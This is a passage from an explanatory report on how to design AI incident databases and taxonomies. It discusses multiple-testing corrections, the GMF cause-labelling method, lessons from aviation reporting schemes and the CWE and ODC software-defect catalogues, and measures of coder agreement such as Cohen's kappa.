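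Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of fields offers some protection. Each field is then tested at about 0.08%, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The unchecked answers in the earlier example would easily pass this stricter test, because chance would put 16 of the 20 recurrences among those 40 incidents less than once in ten million tries. So when a feature has a very large effect, the number of other fields hardly changes whether the test detects it.

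The strict test could miss a weaker feature. Suppose the 40 incidents recur at 20% and the other 160 at 7.5%, so that 8 and 12 recur, still 20 in total. Chance would produce a gap that large a few per cent of the time, so the feature passes the ordinary test and fails the strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting it among 60 fields, the analyst would need roughly 700 incidents in the cell instead of 200. If the analyst had picked ten fields in advance, the threshold would be 0.5% and roughly 540 incidents would be enough, which is still far more than 200.

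Another safeguard is to look for patterns in one half of the data and test them on the other. Each of the three false findings expected in the first half has a 5% chance of passing the second test, so the expected number of false findings falls to 0.15. Splitting the data also halves the amount available for finding real effects.

Neither safeguard corrects for how people collected the incidents. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo. Anyone testing whether an incident's country predicts its type would find a strong link there that would hold up under the strict threshold and a random split of the data. But Atherton deliberately searched Kosovo's local press because of reports of manipulated election media, so the link may partly reflect that search rather than a difference between Kosovo and other places.

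### Recording a feature without classifying by it

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because recording a feature and classifying by it are separate decisions. The hidden-feature argument is about what to record. The ugly duckling theorem is about grouping, the 864 cells come from crossing characteristics, and the false findings come from testing fields without correcting for how many are tested. A database could hold 60 fields for each incident, classify incidents by three of them, and leave the rest unused until someone has a reason to test one.

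This would dissolve the conflict completely if fields were free and coders could always fill them in. Neither is true.

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) report that one person needed 20 to 30 minutes to classify an incident by its technical features when this meant writing new labels, and about three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. At those rates, classifying 1,836 incidents would take 612 to 918 hours with new labels, or 92 to 153 hours with existing ones. A second coder would double the total hours.

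Besides taking time, recording more features can raise privacy concerns. The most useful facts about a chatbot failure may be in logs of what users typed, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover identities from such logs even when companies remove names. Longer forms may also discourage people from filling them in. CSET argues in *AI Incident Collection* that collection should serve clear goals and provide information people can act on, with periodic checks that it does. By that standard, the possibility that a feature will matter one day is a weak reason to record it, although it's the only reason available for a feature nobody has tested.

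A harder limit is that outsiders can't obtain some of the facts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that AI incident databases rely mainly on trade and news media, and cites several critics who say that media reports don't give developers enough information to avoid repeating mistakes. If a database added a field called "answers checked against published terms", coders still wouldn't know whether anyone at Air Canada had checked the answers, and they would have to enter "unknown" for most incidents.

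The known cases would also not be a fair sample of the rest. Outsiders learn about a company's checks mostly through lawsuits, regulators or leaks, which probably reveal them more often after serious or repeated harm. If the database records the checks in 30 of 200 cases, and those 30 are the ones that went to court, their recurrence rate may differ greatly from that of the other 170.

Some of these gaps close with time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template asks for the likely cause at first and the definitive root cause in the final report, while the OECD and CSET templates ask for detailed causal categories from the start. Leaving a field empty until an investigation ends does little harm, but requiring an answer on the first day encourages reporters to guess, and later readers may mistake the guess for a finding.

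### Inferring causes and labelling the guesses

Someone who has only press reports can still make an informed guess about the cause of an incident. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor designed, lets them do so without presenting the guess as fact. The AI Incident Database needed such a taxonomy. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, the database's own account of its early progress, acknowledged that the database still lacked a rigorous technical one.

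GMF has three lists. The first covers what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The second covers the methods and technologies behind it, and the third the technical causes of its failure. The order matters, because press reports nearly always reveal the goal, often reveal the method, and seldom reveal the cause. The coder works from one to the next:

1. Read the reports and identify the system's goal.
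2. Find earlier incidents in the database with the same goal, and see which methods those systems used.
3. Choose the likely methods, using the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge of how such systems usually work.
4. Search again for incidents with the same methods.
5. Choose the likely causes on the same basis.

For each label, the coder selects a passage that supports it, explains the reasoning in a comment, and marks the label as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than average). A coder who finds nothing suitable in the lists can add a new entry.

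Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method on a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The reports make clear that the software's goal was translation, which leads the coder to two earlier translation incidents, one involving gender bias in Google Translate and the other a racial slur in a Chinese app. One press report says that Facebook had announced a move to neural networks for translation, and another passage says that the number of Arabic dialects makes the language difficult for such services. The coder uses this evidence and expert knowledge to infer that the methods were a neural network and "distributional learning", and that the causes were "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

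The explanation is plausible, but Facebook did not confirm it in any of the passages shown. Perhaps the training data included plenty of the man's dialect and the fault was elsewhere. A later researcher can use the labels to search for translation failures that may have the same cause, and can use the passages and comments to dispute the explanation.

Keeping the guesses separate also has a statistical benefit. If coders working from press reports on the 200 chatbot incidents guess wrongly in one case in five whether the answers were checked, they will label 64 incidents "never checked", of which only 32 belong there. The recurrence rate falls from 40% to about 21% in that group and rises from 2.5% to nearly 5% in the other, so a 16-fold difference shrinks to less than fivefold. If the coders have marked which labels are known, an analyst can run the test on those alone and see whether the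 difference grows, though the known cases may be unrepresentative for the reasons above.

One weakness of the method is that earlier labels influence later ones. If coders attribute the first few translation errors to distributional bias, anyone who looks up similar cases will see that label and be more likely to use it again. After 50 incidents, the database could appear to show that bias causes most translation failures, even though coders had only repeated an early guess. Readers can tell from the "potential" mark that each label is uncertain, but not that the guesses depend on each other.

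Pittaras and McGregor report 41 classified incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time, with an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes each. That makes about 304 labels, of which 48.68% were known and 51.32% potential. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the large number of labels partly to complex systems and incidents with several causes, and partly to the lack of technical detail in the reports. The coders were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise, so the even split is probably not due to inexperience.

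GMF has grown since then, but nobody has applied it to the full database. Sidhu and colleagues found the same for every taxonomy there. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most common labels in each field but gives no total. The largest count is 74 incidents, for known use of visual object detection, so GMF covers at least that many. It would need to cover about 228 of today's incidents to match its original 12.4% coverage.

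The page largely confirms that goals are easy to establish. Autonomous driving is the known goal in 37 incidents and face recognition in 24, while only three incidents have a "potential" goal. The five most common known causes have 232 labels in total and the five most common potential causes have 110, which is more surprising because outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed.

Some of the known causes may describe what happened more than the mechanism behind it. "Generalization failure", the most common with 68 incidents, means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from. A coder can often see from a report that a car failed to cope with an unusual road, but this doesn't explain which part of the design or the training data was at fault. "Unsafe exposure or access" and "misinformation generation hazard", also in the top five, can be seen from reports in much the same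 way. By contrast, "limited dataset" and "underfitting" are claims about how someone built the system, and they appear in the top five only as potential causes. An engineer may therefore not know what to fix even when a "known" label is accurate.

### The limits of observed features

Designers could avoid this guesswork by recording only what reports show directly. But in *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 poster that compares three incident databases, Turri and Dzombak use terms from biology to distinguish phenotypical categories, which describe what anyone can observe, from genotypical categories, which describe the underlying factors. They argue that a taxonomy that relies too heavily on phenotypical categories oversimplifies the data and makes genotypical ones hard to identify.

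The comparison shows that the databases recorded little about causes. Most fields cover matters such as sector and location. The poster lists four fields under "harm cause", the probable level of intent, the type of harm, whether it was a near miss and the basis on which the harm was unevenly distributed, but none of them describes a technical mechanism.

Turri and Dzombak still want databases to record observable details, but more of them and of a different kind: the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and perhaps the model's weights. They also want longer timelines that include changes to the data and any retraining. In the Air Canada case, knowing when the airline last changed its bereavement policy and when it last updated the chatbot might settle the cause. If the policy changed after the last update, an outdated script becomes the likely explanation.

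They argue that this matters more for AI than for older technologies. In other industries, many systems often share the same faulty physical component, so one investigation can explain failures in all of them. AI failures have so far tended to depend on the particular system and its context. If that is right, inferring a cause from similar incidents, as GMF coders do, is less reliable for AI failures than for a cracked bolt. Systems built on the same language model may be an exception, since they share a component.

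Companies hold nearly all of this detail. Four years after the poster, Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) still listed moving from observable characteristics to underlying causes as a challenge. She proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that investigators could validate, and a channel for engineers to report failures without being identified. She also suggested linking incident reports to registries of AI systems, so that some of the facts would already be on file when an incident occurred.

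Until such sources exist, outside coders can preserve the most information by recording both the label they are sure of, which explains little, and the more explanatory label, marked as doubtful.

### A procedure for choosing fields

How a designer should treat a feature depends on whether people know it matters, suspect it does, or haven't thought of it.

A feature belongs in the classification if the designer can name a decision that depends on it and can expect coders to find its value in most reports. For a regulator, type and severity of harm qualify because reporting duties depend on them. For an engineer with access to internal records, the type of technical failure qualifies because Paul and Nandy's tests showed that different failures need different safeguards. Before combining any of these features into a grid, the designer should divide the number of incidents by the number of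 cells. If that gives two incidents per cell, some of the features have to be recorded as separate fields instead.

**Suspected features.** These go into the record but not into the classification. Candidates include Williams and Yampolskiy's system properties, such as how easily an operator can correct a system, and the causes in GMF. There will always be more candidates than coders have time for, so the designer needs to compare the value of each field with its cost:

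expected benefit = chance that the feature matters × chance that the fact will be unavailable later × harm that knowing it would prevent

Adding one field to the records of the 200 chatbot incidents, at three minutes each, takes ten hours. If there is a 5% chance that the feature matters, a 50% chance that nobody could recover it later, and 16 recurrences to prevent if it does matter, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 16 = 0.4 recurrences prevented. If each recurrence costs a customer about $650, as in Moffatt's case, the ten hours save about $260, which is hardly worth it, but they would be well worth it if each recurrence could kill someone. These probabilities are guesses, as they always will be in practice, but the comparison supports two rules that don't depend on exact figures. Severe incidents should get more fields than minor ones, and facts that disappear, such as the model version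 or the state of its logs, should be recorded before facts that will still be in the newspaper archive in ten years.

For each suspected feature, coders should mark values as known, potential or unknown. The designer should write down which outcome the feature should predict and in which direction, then test that prediction on incidents added later. The test's threshold should account for the number of features being tested. If the feature passes, the designer can add it to the classification. If it fails, the designer should first check whether there were enough incidents to detect a useful effect. With only 200 incidents, the weaker version of the chatbot example would probably fail even though the effect was real.

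No one can create a field for a feature that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help find one, because it predicts new types only within the categories that coders already use. But someone who suspects that incidents in the same cell differ in a way the fields don't record can compare the original reports of those that turned out differently.

In the chatbot example, a reader could compare the 20 incidents that recurred with a random 20 of the 180 that didn't. Unchecked answers would appear in 16 of the first group and, on average, about three of the second. An attentive reader might well notice that difference after reading 40 reports, without coding all 200. This works only if the reports mention what the companies checked. Because the reader was looking for a pattern, the result may be another chance finding, so the reader should add the feature to the list of suspected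 ones and test it in the same way on new incidents.

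## How aviation and software security handled the same choice

Aviation and software security have long experience choosing which features to record. In each field, people built a very detailed scheme and then a shorter version for routine use. Software engineers also devised a test for whether a characteristic is worth recording.

### Aviation's long form and its shorter version

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, collects accident and incident reports from governments using a taxonomy called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting). European authorities use it through reporting software called ECCAIRS. According to ECCAIRS's *Taxonomy Browser*, each record describes "entities", such as an aircraft or an engine. Each entity has attributes, many of which have a fixed list of values. ADREP is therefore a scheme of characteristics, but it is far longer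 than any of the AI schemes.

A few attributes classify the whole event. According to ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), one records severity (accident, serious incident or incident) and another records the type of event, using 37 categories. A coder can assign several categories to the same event, so a crash with two aspects doesn't have to fit into one class.

Most of the other attributes record details, such as whether the co-pilot's charts showed terrain contours. ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation 1.3.0.12*, the April 2013 list of attributes, is 91 pages long. The lists of values take up even more space. The "descriptive factors" fill 113 pages in ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation 1.3.0.12 V4 CD Descriptive Factors* (2013), and the "explanatory factors", which include dizziness and heart attacks, fill another 29 in ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation 1.3.0.12 V4 CD Explanatory Factors* (2013). ICAO says it is updating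 the taxonomy.

Some of this detail helps in choosing a remedy. For helicopters, ADREP has one field for whether immersion suits were available and another for whether the occupants wore them. An operator that had no suits needs to buy some, but if suits were available and the occupants didn't wear them, it needs a rule or better training. A coder can fill in both fields only if someone examined the helicopter or interviewed the survivors.

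ADREP also puts events in order. ICAO tells coders to enter whatever led to a crash before the crash itself, or "Unknown" if they can't identify it. For an event's location, ICAO distinguishes "Unknown", meaning nobody can establish it, from "Not reported". AI incident records could use the same distinction. Air Canada presumably knew what kind of chatbot it had, so "not reported" would describe the gap in that record better than "unknown".

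The shorter version is the Reduced Interface Taxonomy (RIT). EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation organisations to report safety events in a format compatible with ADREP, but most have their own databases and don't use ECCAIRS. ECCAIRS (2018) describes the RIT as an agreed subset of attributes that lets these organisations report from their own systems. ECCAIRS's *RIT-E5X Data Files* explains that the RIT is shorter because the European aviation community decided to focus on the fields that EU law makes mandatory, plus some "essential" ones.

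The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) describes an earlier assessment that found reports incomplete and of low quality, which made them hard to combine across countries. The regulation therefore made certain fields mandatory and required quality checks. A UK version of one of its articles, *Quality and content of occurrence reports*, calls for checks that the stored report is consistent with the information first collected.

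Even the reduced taxonomy (RIT) is large. *Implementation of the ECCAIRS electronic data transfer file (E5X)* (2015), from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, put it at more than 150 attributes and 120 lists of values. EASA therefore selected a smaller set for the large organisations that report to it, to balance the value of the data against what those organisations could feasibly implement. The RIT now has a little over 280 fields, according to ECCAIRS. The two figures may not count the same things, but if they do, the RIT has nearly doubled in size. A short list can still be hard to use. *Reporting software solution*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), reports that two of the required attributes were difficult to match to organisations' own taxonomies.

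EASA also has a rule that reduces the need for an "other" category. Coders look for the most specific value first, and if none fits, they move up one level at a time until one does. If the same rule were applied to the MIT domain taxonomy, a coder who couldn't choose a subdomain for a false chatbot answer would record "Misinformation" instead of guessing or choosing "other".

### Pilots' own accounts

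In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily describe what happened in their own words. They don't need to know the taxonomy, because NASA's analysts code the reports. The analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who wrote it, and remove details that could identify anyone.

The resulting database record has a short synopsis, the narrative and coded fields such as the phase of flight, the type of anomaly and human factors like fatigue or distraction. A researcher can use the fields to find a few hundred relevant reports, then read the narratives for patterns that nobody thought to create a field for, such as several pilots mentioning that two switches look alike.

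The Federal Aviation Administration also encourages reporting by generally waiving penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. But people still choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often incidents occur either.

### Nearly a thousand software weaknesses

Software security uses a catalogue. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw, or "weaknesses", in software and hardware. A "vulnerability" is a particular flaw in a particular product. Each published vulnerability has its own record, known as a CVE, and coders map it to one or more weaknesses.

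Version 5.0 appeared on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The list has 1,477 entries in total, including groupings and other entries that organise the weaknesses. MITRE (2019) counted 808 weaknesses in September 2019, so the catalogue has grown by about 18% in seven years.

The weaknesses form a hierarchy. MITRE defines its levels by how many "dimensions" an entry specifies, out of behaviour, property, technology, language and resource.

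| Level | Dimensions specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Most general level | Improper access control |
| Class | 1 or 2 | Improper privilege management |
| Base | 2 or 3 | Execution with unnecessary privileges |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | Unencrypted data transmission in J2EE, a Java platform |

The largest catalogue in the field is thus built out of characteristics. Version 5.0 makes this explicit by giving the dimensions their own fields. In a test file for the new format, MITRE splits "improper access control" into a behaviour ("access control") and a property of that behaviour ("improper"). An analyst could use such fields to find all weaknesses that involve the same behaviour, even those far apart in the hierarchy. The new format also has an "Overlaps" relationship, which lets editors record that two entries are not mutually exclusive.

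Because a list of this length is hard to use, MITRE offers a simplified view for mapping published vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes this view as incomplete by design. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* quotes the US National Vulnerability Database as saying that it uses the view and helped select the view's entries. *CWE Counts* also finds that the vast majority of the weaknesses assigned to vulnerabilities belong to the view. Using this finding as evidence that a short list is enough is partly circular, because the database's own staff choose from that list.

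MITRE used to convert vulnerabilities' labels to a smaller set before compiling its annual ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, which hid the more specific weaknesses. In 2025 it counted the original labels instead, and improper privilege management had 219 vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) calculates that it would have had 633 if the more specific entries below it had counted towards it, which would probably have kept it in the top 25. The lower count did not mean that software was safer, because about two thirds of the 633 vulnerabilities had more specific labels, such as execution with unnecessary privileges, which had 88.

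An analyst who has the specific labels can add them up to get 633, but one who has only the total can't work out how many programs ran with unnecessary privileges. This favours recording the specific entry and using the broad one for summaries.

However, specific labels take more work to assign. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025) reports that 9,468 vulnerability records, 24% of the dataset, needed their mappings reviewed. MITRE used a language model with access to the whole catalogue to suggest more precise entries. According to MITRE, people often choose an entry that is too broad, or need reminding to map the underlying weakness and not just its impact. Mapping only the impact resembles the confusion between cause and harm in AI taxonomies.

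In April 2026 MITRE added a view to the CWE that collects common weaknesses in AI products. It introduced two new categories but no new weaknesses, so existing entries already described at least some of what goes wrong in AI software. (OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a separate list for language-model applications.) The CWE covers flaws an attacker can exploit, so it can't replace an incident taxonomy, which must also cover failures with no attacker, such as an airline chatbot misstating a refund policy.

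### Seven kingdoms, or causes and consequences

Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw (2005), in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, argued for a short list. They wanted programmers to understand and remember the common security errors, and thought people could keep at most about seven groups in mind. They called each broad group a "kingdom" and each specific error a "phylum". The seven kingdoms are input validation and representation, API abuse (misusing the interface to other code), security features, time and state, errors, code quality, and encapsulation.

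The list was designed around seven groups, but it has an eighth, "environment", for problems outside the source code that still affect security, such as a badly configured server.

The kingdoms are useful for teaching because a programmer who remembers "input validation" will think to check what users type. They are less useful for deciding what to fix, since one kingdom contains many errors with different remedies. Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw put the detail in the phyla, which people could add to without changing the kingdoms. The CWE later absorbed the scheme, and MITRE still lists an entry called "7PK - Environment". A long catalogue can use a short list to group its entries, but the short list has too little detail to reconstruct the catalogue.

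The Bugs Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), replaces the list with a structure that describes each weakness by a cause, an operation and a consequence (Bojanova, 2024). The consequence of one weakness can be the cause of the next, so the framework represents a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses.

One example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. A user could send a short message and claim that it was long. Because the software did not check the claimed length, it used the wrong size, read past the end of the message, and sent back whatever was in memory, which could include passwords. The label "out-of-bounds read" records only the last part of this chain. The framework also records the missing check, which the programmers had to fix. The CWE has "compound" entries for some combinations of weaknesses,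 but someone has to write each one.

A structure like this needs fewer terms than a catalogue. For example, a hypothetical scheme with ten causes, five operations and eight consequences has 23 terms, which could describe up to 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 weaknesses. Many of these combinations would make no sense, so the designers also have to specify which are valid.

The Air Canada case also forms a chain, from the false answer to the full-price tickets to the refused refund. Someone could have intervened at each link, and neither MIT classification shows these points. But the cause of the false answer, which would be the first link, is missing. The Bugs Framework works for software partly because analysts can often read the code or the fix.

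### A test for whether a characteristic deserves its place

Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) at IBM wanted to learn from software defects while a product was still in development. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, they looked for a middle way between two existing practices. Some companies counted defects over time and fitted statistical curves, which helped them estimate how many remained but not decide what to change. Others held meetings to trace individual defects to their causes, which was informative but took too long to do for every defect.

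Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) instead records a few attributes of every defect, mainly its type. The programmer who fixes the defect chooses one of eight types based on what the fix changed, and each type is associated with a part of the development process.

| Defect type | What the correction changes | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A capability, enough to require a design change | Design |
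| Interface | How components communicate | Detailed design |
| Algorithm | How the program does a task, without a design change | Detailed design |
| Timing/serialisation | How programs share resources | Detailed design |
| Checking | Tests on data before the program uses it | Detailed design or coding |
| Assignment | A few lines, such as a starting value | Coding |
| Build/package/merge | How the pieces of the product fit together | Library tools |
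| Documentation | Manuals and notes | Publications |

The type describes the correction the programmer has just written, so the programmer doesn't have to speculate about why someone made the mistake. The type is an observed feature that gives evidence about an underlying cause.

A second attribute, the trigger, is the condition that exposed the defect, such as a heavy workload or recovery from an error. Chillarege and colleagues use it to judge the testing. If heavy workloads keep exposing defects for customers but exposed hardly any during testing, the testers probably didn't put the product under enough load.

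The designers kept defect types whose distribution shifts as a product moves through development. Teams should find most design mistakes early, so the share of function defects should fall between early and late testing. If it stays high, the product is less mature than scheduled, and the team should re-inspect the design instead of just running more tests. Chillarege and colleagues also require the types together to cover the whole process, so that a problem at any stage shows up in at least one of them.

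This offers a way to test any proposed characteristic. Suppose a team finds 100 defects in early testing and another 100 in late testing.

| Characteristic | Early testing | Late testing |
|---|---|---|
| Defect type is "function" | 30 | 10 |
| Someone found it on a Monday | 20 | 21 |

If the stage made no difference, the 40 function defects would split about evenly. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 10 less than once in a thousand tries. The defect type therefore gives information about the stage of development. The day of the week apparently doesn't, so a team that recorded both could stop recording the day.

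The evidence in the 1992 paper comes from pilot projects at IBM. In one, the share of function defects rose late in development when it should have fallen, a sign that the design still needed work. In another, few of the triggers from a design review involved compatibility with other products, which suggested that the reviewers lacked experience with those products.

These cases show that the method can help a team identify a specific action to take. They are weaker evidence that it improves software, because the people who developed the method also reported the results, and the pilots weren't compared with similar projects that didn't use ODC. The shift in distribution is also less surprising because the designers chose the types for their connection to stages of development. Still, the pilots show that teams could use ordinary project data to detect a departure from the expected pattern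 early enough to act on it.

IBM's later version of ODC has eight attributes. The person who finds a defect records the activity under way, the trigger and the impact, and the person who fixes it records the other five, including the type. An AI incident form could divide the work the same way, with the user recording what harm occurred and the developer recording the technical cause.

### Applying the test to AI incidents

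An AI developer could apply the ODC test to its own records by comparing failures found in training, in pre-release testing and after release. Nearly every case in a public incident database happens after deployment, so analysts need something else to compare, such as incidents before and after a company adds a safeguard. If the mix of failure types stays the same after a company adds a safeguard against one type, either the safeguard doesn't work or the types don't separate the failures it prevents from other failures.

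Among the MIT characteristics, timing probably wouldn't work in a public database, but intent looks more promising. Malicious intent was rare in the incidents Williams and Yampolskiy examined in 2021, while malicious use was the most common failure in the generative AI incidents Li and colleagues studied. The difference may come from the technology, the press's interest in deepfakes, or both. Press interest was less of a problem for IBM because its programmers classified the defects their own process found, newsworthy or not.

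A characteristic can also pass the test without being relevant to risk, because its distribution can shift just because testers started looking for something new. Severity would fail the test if the share of severe incidents never changed, but a scheme that decides which incidents a company must report should still include it.

### Investigators' access

The detailed schemes in aviation and software depend on people who know a lot about each case they classify. Accident investigators can examine wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance logs, and in ODC the programmer who fixed a defect also classifies it. People who classify AI incidents mostly work from press reports, so they would leave most of a 150-field form blank.

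Getting incident data in aviation also took more than a good form. The European Commission reports that under the EU's earlier rules, individuals feared repercussions for reporting. Governments held back data from the shared European repository because they worried that others would use it for purposes such as comparing safety performance. To address these fears, the 2014 regulation included rules on confidentiality and a principle called "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. AI companies have similar reasons to stay silent, so a longer incident form won't produce much more information unless they are required to fill it in or protected when they do.

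### Measures of exposure

Airlines and regulators count flights, so an analyst can divide the number of accidents in an ADREP category by the number of flights to get a rate. Most AI incident categories have no comparable count to divide by.

Software security doesn't have a rate for each kind of mistake either. The CWE Top 25 ranks weaknesses by how many published vulnerabilities they have and how severe these are on average, without accounting for how often programmers had the opportunity to make each mistake. The CWE catalogue is still useful, because a programmer who knows that a program shouldn't run with unnecessary privileges can prevent the flaw without knowing its rate. An AI catalogue can help designers in the same way.

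### Stability of the technology

The work of writing a detailed entry is worthwhile if the same failure keeps happening, as it often does in software. In a US government review of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, 41.5% belonged to categories that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, such as passwords written into a program's code (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*).

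Aviation changes slowly enough for its authorities to freeze a taxonomy. In 2015, EASA announced that the structure of the RIT would stay fixed until 2018, except for compatible additions, which gave companies time to adapt their software. A similar freeze on an AI taxonomy from late 2022 to late 2025 would have begun around the release of ChatGPT and still been in place when agents that delete files and databases arrived.

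Even in an established field, restructuring a classification takes a lot of work. Version 5.0 of the CWE made major changes to 1,179 of the 1,450 entries (81%) in the previous version. To avoid breaking tools that depend on the old format, MITRE released a parallel version in that format on the same day.

An AI catalogue might take less work to update if it had levels like those of the CWE. The CWE's entry for a flaw in one Java platform is useful only while people use that platform, but its entry for "improper access control" also applies to systems built after MITRE wrote it. An AI catalogue could put lasting descriptions, such as "the system took an action that nobody could undo", at the top and details of particular models or tools at the lowest level, where editors can replace them without changing the rest.

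## Testing whether coders agree and whether the categories fit

A category such as "the system took an action that nobody could undo" is useful only if different coders assign it to the same incidents. To test this, a designer can have two coders classify the same incidents independently and compare their labels. Even if the labels match, the designer must still check whether the categories fit the incidents and help anyone make a decision.

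### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents to which both coders gave the same label. But coders who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often.

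Suppose two coders decide whether the harm in each of 100 incidents was intentional.

| | Coder B: intentional | Coder B: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: intentional | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Coder A: unintentional | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 55 = 80 incidents. By chance, both would choose "intentional" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases and "unintentional" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so expected agreement is 54%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. On a widely used scale, this is "moderate" agreement, while values above 0.60 are "substantial" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

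The table also shows that in 15 of the 20 disagreements, only coder A saw intent. Coder A may be counting cases where a company knowingly accepted a risk. If so, a clearer definition of "intentional" would resolve many of these disagreements. If the disagreements were split evenly between the coders, a lack of detail in the reports would be a more likely explanation, and a new definition would help less.

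The number of categories affects kappa in two ways. With two equally common categories, chance produces 50% agreement, so 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. With 24 equally common categories, chance produces only about 4%, and the same 80% gives 0.79. But a longer list has more boundaries for coders to disagree about, so they are less likely to reach 80%. Merging categories never lowers observed agreement, but it loses information about how incidents differ. If there were only one category, coders would always agree, but their labels would be uninformative.

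### High agreement on a useless scheme

Raw agreement is high whenever nearly all incidents belong in one category. Suppose two coders apply the MIT timing characteristic to 100 incidents and both choose "post-deployment" for 96 of them. Each coder labels a different two of the remaining four "pre-deployment". They agree on 96% of incidents, yet kappa is about −0.02, because the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher than 96%.

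Kappa exposes this problem but misses others. Coders could classify incidents by the first letter of the developer's name and get a kappa close to 1, although the letter has no bearing on risk. They can also agree because they share an assumption. If two coders assumed that Air Canada's chatbot was a language model, they would agree on the underlying cause without either knowing what it was.

Designers can't directly compare coders' agreement on a single characteristic with their agreement on a list of categories. If coders agree on each of three characteristics 85% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all three for only about 61% of incidents (0.85³). If they agreed 70% of the time when using a list, they would agree on an incident's complete classification more often with the list.

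### Tests with human coders

In its early work, CSET had two annotators independently classify each incident. Colleagues then reviewed the labels, and CSET checked a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database. The database's page on CSET's taxonomy gives no agreement figure, although double coding produces the data needed to calculate one. It lists the final answer as "unclear" for intent in 24 of 100 incidents and for the type of technical failure in 22. Peer review can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another pair of annotators would have reached the same answers.

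*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy with six classes of failure in systems built on language models. An engineer at Meta classified 20 of Bajaj's 50 incidents using only the class definitions and incident descriptions. The engineer's labels matched Bajaj's on all 20, while chance would have produced 21% agreement.

Twenty cases are too few to establish perfect agreement. Coders who disagreed on 14% of incidents in the long run would still agree on 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, which would put kappa at about 0.82. That would still be a good result, but it would rest on one outside coder. That coder had written a related paper on failures in AI agents, which Bajaj discloses, and may think about failures much as Bajaj does. The sample also left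 out one of the six classes, for which Bajaj had no real incidents.

The engineer found four of the 20 cases ambiguous. Two involved invented legal advice or citations, which could count as model failures because of their mechanism or as compliance failures because of their consequences. Both coders classified them by their consequences. With only two coders, it is hard to know whether they did so because of the definitions or because they happened to share a preference.

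Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84 for their catalogue of failures in compound AI systems, but only after two rounds of reconciliation. They don't describe those rounds or give the kappa before them. Coders who discuss their disagreements and then relabel the same incidents will nearly always agree more, even if the definitions are no clearer to anyone else. Reconciliation is a good way to improve a codebook, but the improved version needs a test on incidents the coders have not discussed.

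Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more informative figures in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* because they measured agreement before any discussion. They classified 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could have harmed, someone under 18, and calculated agreement between two coders on a random sample of 150. They mostly used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works with more than two coders. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

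Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The coders agreed more about what happened to the child than about why, as one would expect if harms are easier to observe than causes. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure types as provisional. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag for cases where the harm may not have fully happened.

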